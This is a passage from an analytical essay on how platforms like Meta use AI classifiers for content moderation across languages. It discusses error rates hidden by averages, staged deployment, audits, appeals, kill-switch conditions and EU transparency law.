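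Separate thresholds can also be abused. In Kenya, a special threshold for Kikuyu or Luo would in practice apply to one ethnic group, and a government could press the platform to set a lower one for its opponents' language. The platform should publish each threshold with the test results that justify it, and the panel should reject any threshold based only on a group's reputation.

### Meta's automation in 2026

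Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more moderation to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a June Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

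Meta's main evidence is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. But according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees told the Guardian in November that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. They also said that users found mistakes harder to correct than before. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

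Both accounts can be true. Suppose human moderators make 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, 200 of them in Amharic, and AI reduces the total to 8,700, or 13% fewer. Mistakes in Amharic could have doubled to 400 if those in all other languages fell from 9,800 to 8,300. The more decisions Meta makes in English and other large languages, the less a failure in Amharic affects the average. Bengali has far more speakers, but the average could hide its errors in the same way.

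The average also combines different tasks. The early results in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) concern scams, sexual solicitation and the impersonation of celebrities. The new system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A model can detect a fake shop from its web address even if it can't identify which Ethiopian group a politician means by "weeds".

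Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This tests whether a model applies the rules, but not whether the rules themselves are wrong, as the one on "tugeges" was. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. This carries the same risk as it did with Meta's Arabic classifier.

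The employees' account is limited because they were anonymous and gave no error rates or list of languages. It is consistent with the tests in which guard models came close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, although those models were not Meta's. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that a Reuters investigation in August found Meta had explored cutting many teams by up to 60% and dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. That plan covered employees' work in general, so it is weak evidence about moderation.

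Meta could settle most of this by publishing the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations in each language, both for its models and for the people they replace. At present it publishes the share of removals worldwide that were correct, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If Amharic accounted for 1% of removals and half of those were wrong, eliminating those errors would raise the worldwide figure by only half a percentage point.

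### Deploying an imperfect system or waiting

The argument for deploying a weak system is strongest where nobody is moderating. During anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only "two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language, according to a consultancy hired by Meta. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by a network of civil society groups, cites this finding and reports that three people died and 232 homes were destroyed. A classifier that caught 30% of the incitement, like the Swahili one at 0.8, would have found far more than two people could have read.

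Waiting for a better system also allows harm that is easy to overlook, because the posts it would catch go uncaught in the meantime. And a company may wait indefinitely if the local market is too small to cover the cost of better data.

A poor classifier can also do harm that did not exist before. If it mostly misreads one minority's dialect, that minority loses posts and gains little protection. The company may also count the language as covered and stop looking for moderators who speak it. Reversing the decision gets harder as experienced people leave. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

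Meta says it deploys a system only if the system consistently outperforms current methods. That is a good rule if Meta applies it to each language separately, but it is easy to meet where current methods barely exist. A system that catches one harmful post in 50 could pass there and still not be worth having. The validator should also set a minimum standard, such as catching half of the harmful posts in the top 1% of scores.

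Platforms can usually deploy a system in stages. For the first month, it can score live posts without acting on them while local people label a sample. It can then be used to decide which posts moderators read first, where a false positive does little harm. If there are no moderators, it can move flagged posts lower in the feed while the company hires some. Automatic removal should come last, and only for kinds of post where the local test shows enough removals would be correct. A system replacing competent Bengali moderators should outperform them in Bengali before it takes over any of their decisions.

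### Conflict and elections

During a conflict, a missed post can do much more damage. If incitement does 100 units of harm instead of 10, removal is better than doing nothing even when only 7% of flagged posts are harmful. This is the reason for lowering a threshold in an emergency, as Meta did for comments from the Palestinian territories in 2023.

But wrongful removals also become more dangerous in a war. A post that says "They are coming to burn our street tonight" may be a threat or a warning. If deleting a warning also does 100 units of harm, removals need to be right at least half the time. News reports and evidence of atrocities also share vocabulary with incitement, and new code words appear that no test set includes. A threshold chosen in peacetime may therefore be too high or too low during a war.

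In an emergency, it is safer to limit how far a flagged post can spread and have a local moderator read it within minutes. Any lower threshold should expire after, say, seven days unless the panel renews it, because temporary measures easily become permanent. Local reviewers should test the lower threshold on posts from that week, including warnings and pleas for help. If the company has no one who can read the language, it needs to give trusted local organisations a way to reach a named employee who can act at once.

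Elections differ from conflicts because everyone knows the date in advance and because a late correction may be worthless. Meta took five months to restore the "tugeges" comment. If Meta had, two days before a vote, deleted a candidate's reply to a false accusation, restoring it after the vote would not have helped.

Appeals about election posts need an answer within hours. The platform should also finish any changes to its model or thresholds well before the campaign, so that it has time to test the new version. The test should include harmless posts by supporters of each party. If a classifier flags 4% of harmless posts by one party's supporters and 2% of those by the other's, it favours the second party, even if nobody intended that. The platform should publish every government request to remove election content as soon as the law allows.

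### Audits, appeals and local reviewers

A platform needs to keep measuring errors after deployment because the posts, the people writing them and the model all change. To estimate precision, local reviewers in each language should read 100 randomly chosen removals each week, mixed with posts that stayed up so that the reviewers cannot guess the system's decision. Estimating misses requires a larger monthly sample that includes extra high-scoring posts, as the original test set did.

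A language model should not replace these readers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has begun using AI to help measure how common violating posts are. If that AI shares the moderating models' weaknesses, Amharic hate speech could appear rare only because both miss it.

Appeals also provide evidence, but they are easy to misread. Mukherjee and Mathew propose comparing the share of appeals that succeed in different languages, and warn that users in some languages may not know they can appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Amharic. If 200 English speakers and 20 Amharic speakers appeal, and half of each group win, the success rates are equal, but the platform restores 100 English posts and only 10 Amharic ones. Platforms should therefore also report how many people appeal in each language, and explain, in the language of the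 post, why it was removed and how to appeal.

The person hearing an appeal must be able to overrule the model. Meta's policy page says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which an automated process rejected an appeal and allowed no other. Meta had banned Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers, for supposed fraud. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review. This ban and four others that The New York Times asked about show how much harm a wrongful ban can do when nobody reads the appeal, but they are not evidence about Meta's new models, because Meta said its older tools had made them.

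People in the EU can take such disputes to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms whose decisions it reviews. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved during one period. This shows that outside review finds many errors that the companies' own processes did not correct, but 52% is not the platforms' overall error rate, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong.

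Local reviewers should come from the same range of groups as the people who labelled the test set. Every three months they should replace about a quarter of the test cases with recent posts and keep the rest for comparison. Whenever the model changes, the whole test should be rerun. In 2026, according to heise online, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and a validator can learn little about how well one model handles Bengali from the other's results.

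### Conditions for switching the system off

The platform should agree on the conditions for stopping automatic removal before launch, while it has no failure to defend. Suppose a weekly audit checks 100 removals in each language and normally finds about 10 errors. The platform could agree to stop automatic removal in any language where the audit finds 17 or more. Chance alone would trigger a stop in a given language about once a year. If the true error rate doubled to 20%, the audit would trigger a stop in the first week about 81% of the time.

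A weekly audit is too slow to catch some faults. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. The platform can watch for such faults by counting removals in each language every hour. A sudden jump might also come from a real wave of abuse, so a local moderator should immediately read 30 of the removed posts to check.

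| Warning sign | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| 17 or more errors among 100 random removals | Stops automatic removal in that language and sends flagged posts to moderators |
| Removals suddenly double and most of those checked are wrong | Restores the posts and returns to the last version that worked |
| Moderators can't read the queue within a day | Raises the threshold for review and hires more people |
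| The system misses a direct threat that users had reported | Has people read all reports of threats in that language while engineers find the cause |
| The developer changes the model | Keeps the old version running until the new one passes the local test |

The platform must still moderate a language after switching the model off, so it has to keep an older model or a reserve of trained moderators as a backup. It should practise switching to the backup at least once. The panel should have the power to order the switch, because the manager who saved money by automating moderation has an interest in waiting for more evidence.

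### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some of these figures. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. They must also report how many moderators they have for each language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. The reports come out at least every six months, and independent auditors examine the platforms every year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

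Compliance is uneven. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common template. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, which hides minority languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

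The overall figures also show why the law should not treat accuracy as a sufficient measure. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall (the share of violations caught). All three can be true if, for example, 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules and a system catches 52 of them while wrongly flagging two others. It then makes 50 errors in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed nearly half of the violations.

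Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision, but *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that they need not include the post's language. Researchers therefore cannot use these records to check the error rates that platforms report for each language.

The duty to report by language does not cover Amharic, Hindi, Swahili or Bengali, even for a Bengali speaker living in Rome. Meta publishes its moderators' language skills for Türkiye, so companies can report on staff outside the EU. India's 2021 rules, as first issued, required large platforms to publish monthly reports on complaints and removals and to review some automated tools for accuracy and bias, but did not require error rates by language.

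A regulator in Africa or South Asia could adopt the European template with its own list of languages. The list should include more than official languages. In Kenya, those are English and Swahili, so a list limited to them would leave Kikuyu and Luo speakers without figures. The regulator should also ask for separate figures on misses and false positives, the number of posts behind each figure, and the name of whoever labelled those posts. Until a law requires this, a publisher or public body that buys a moderation system can put the same demands in the contract.
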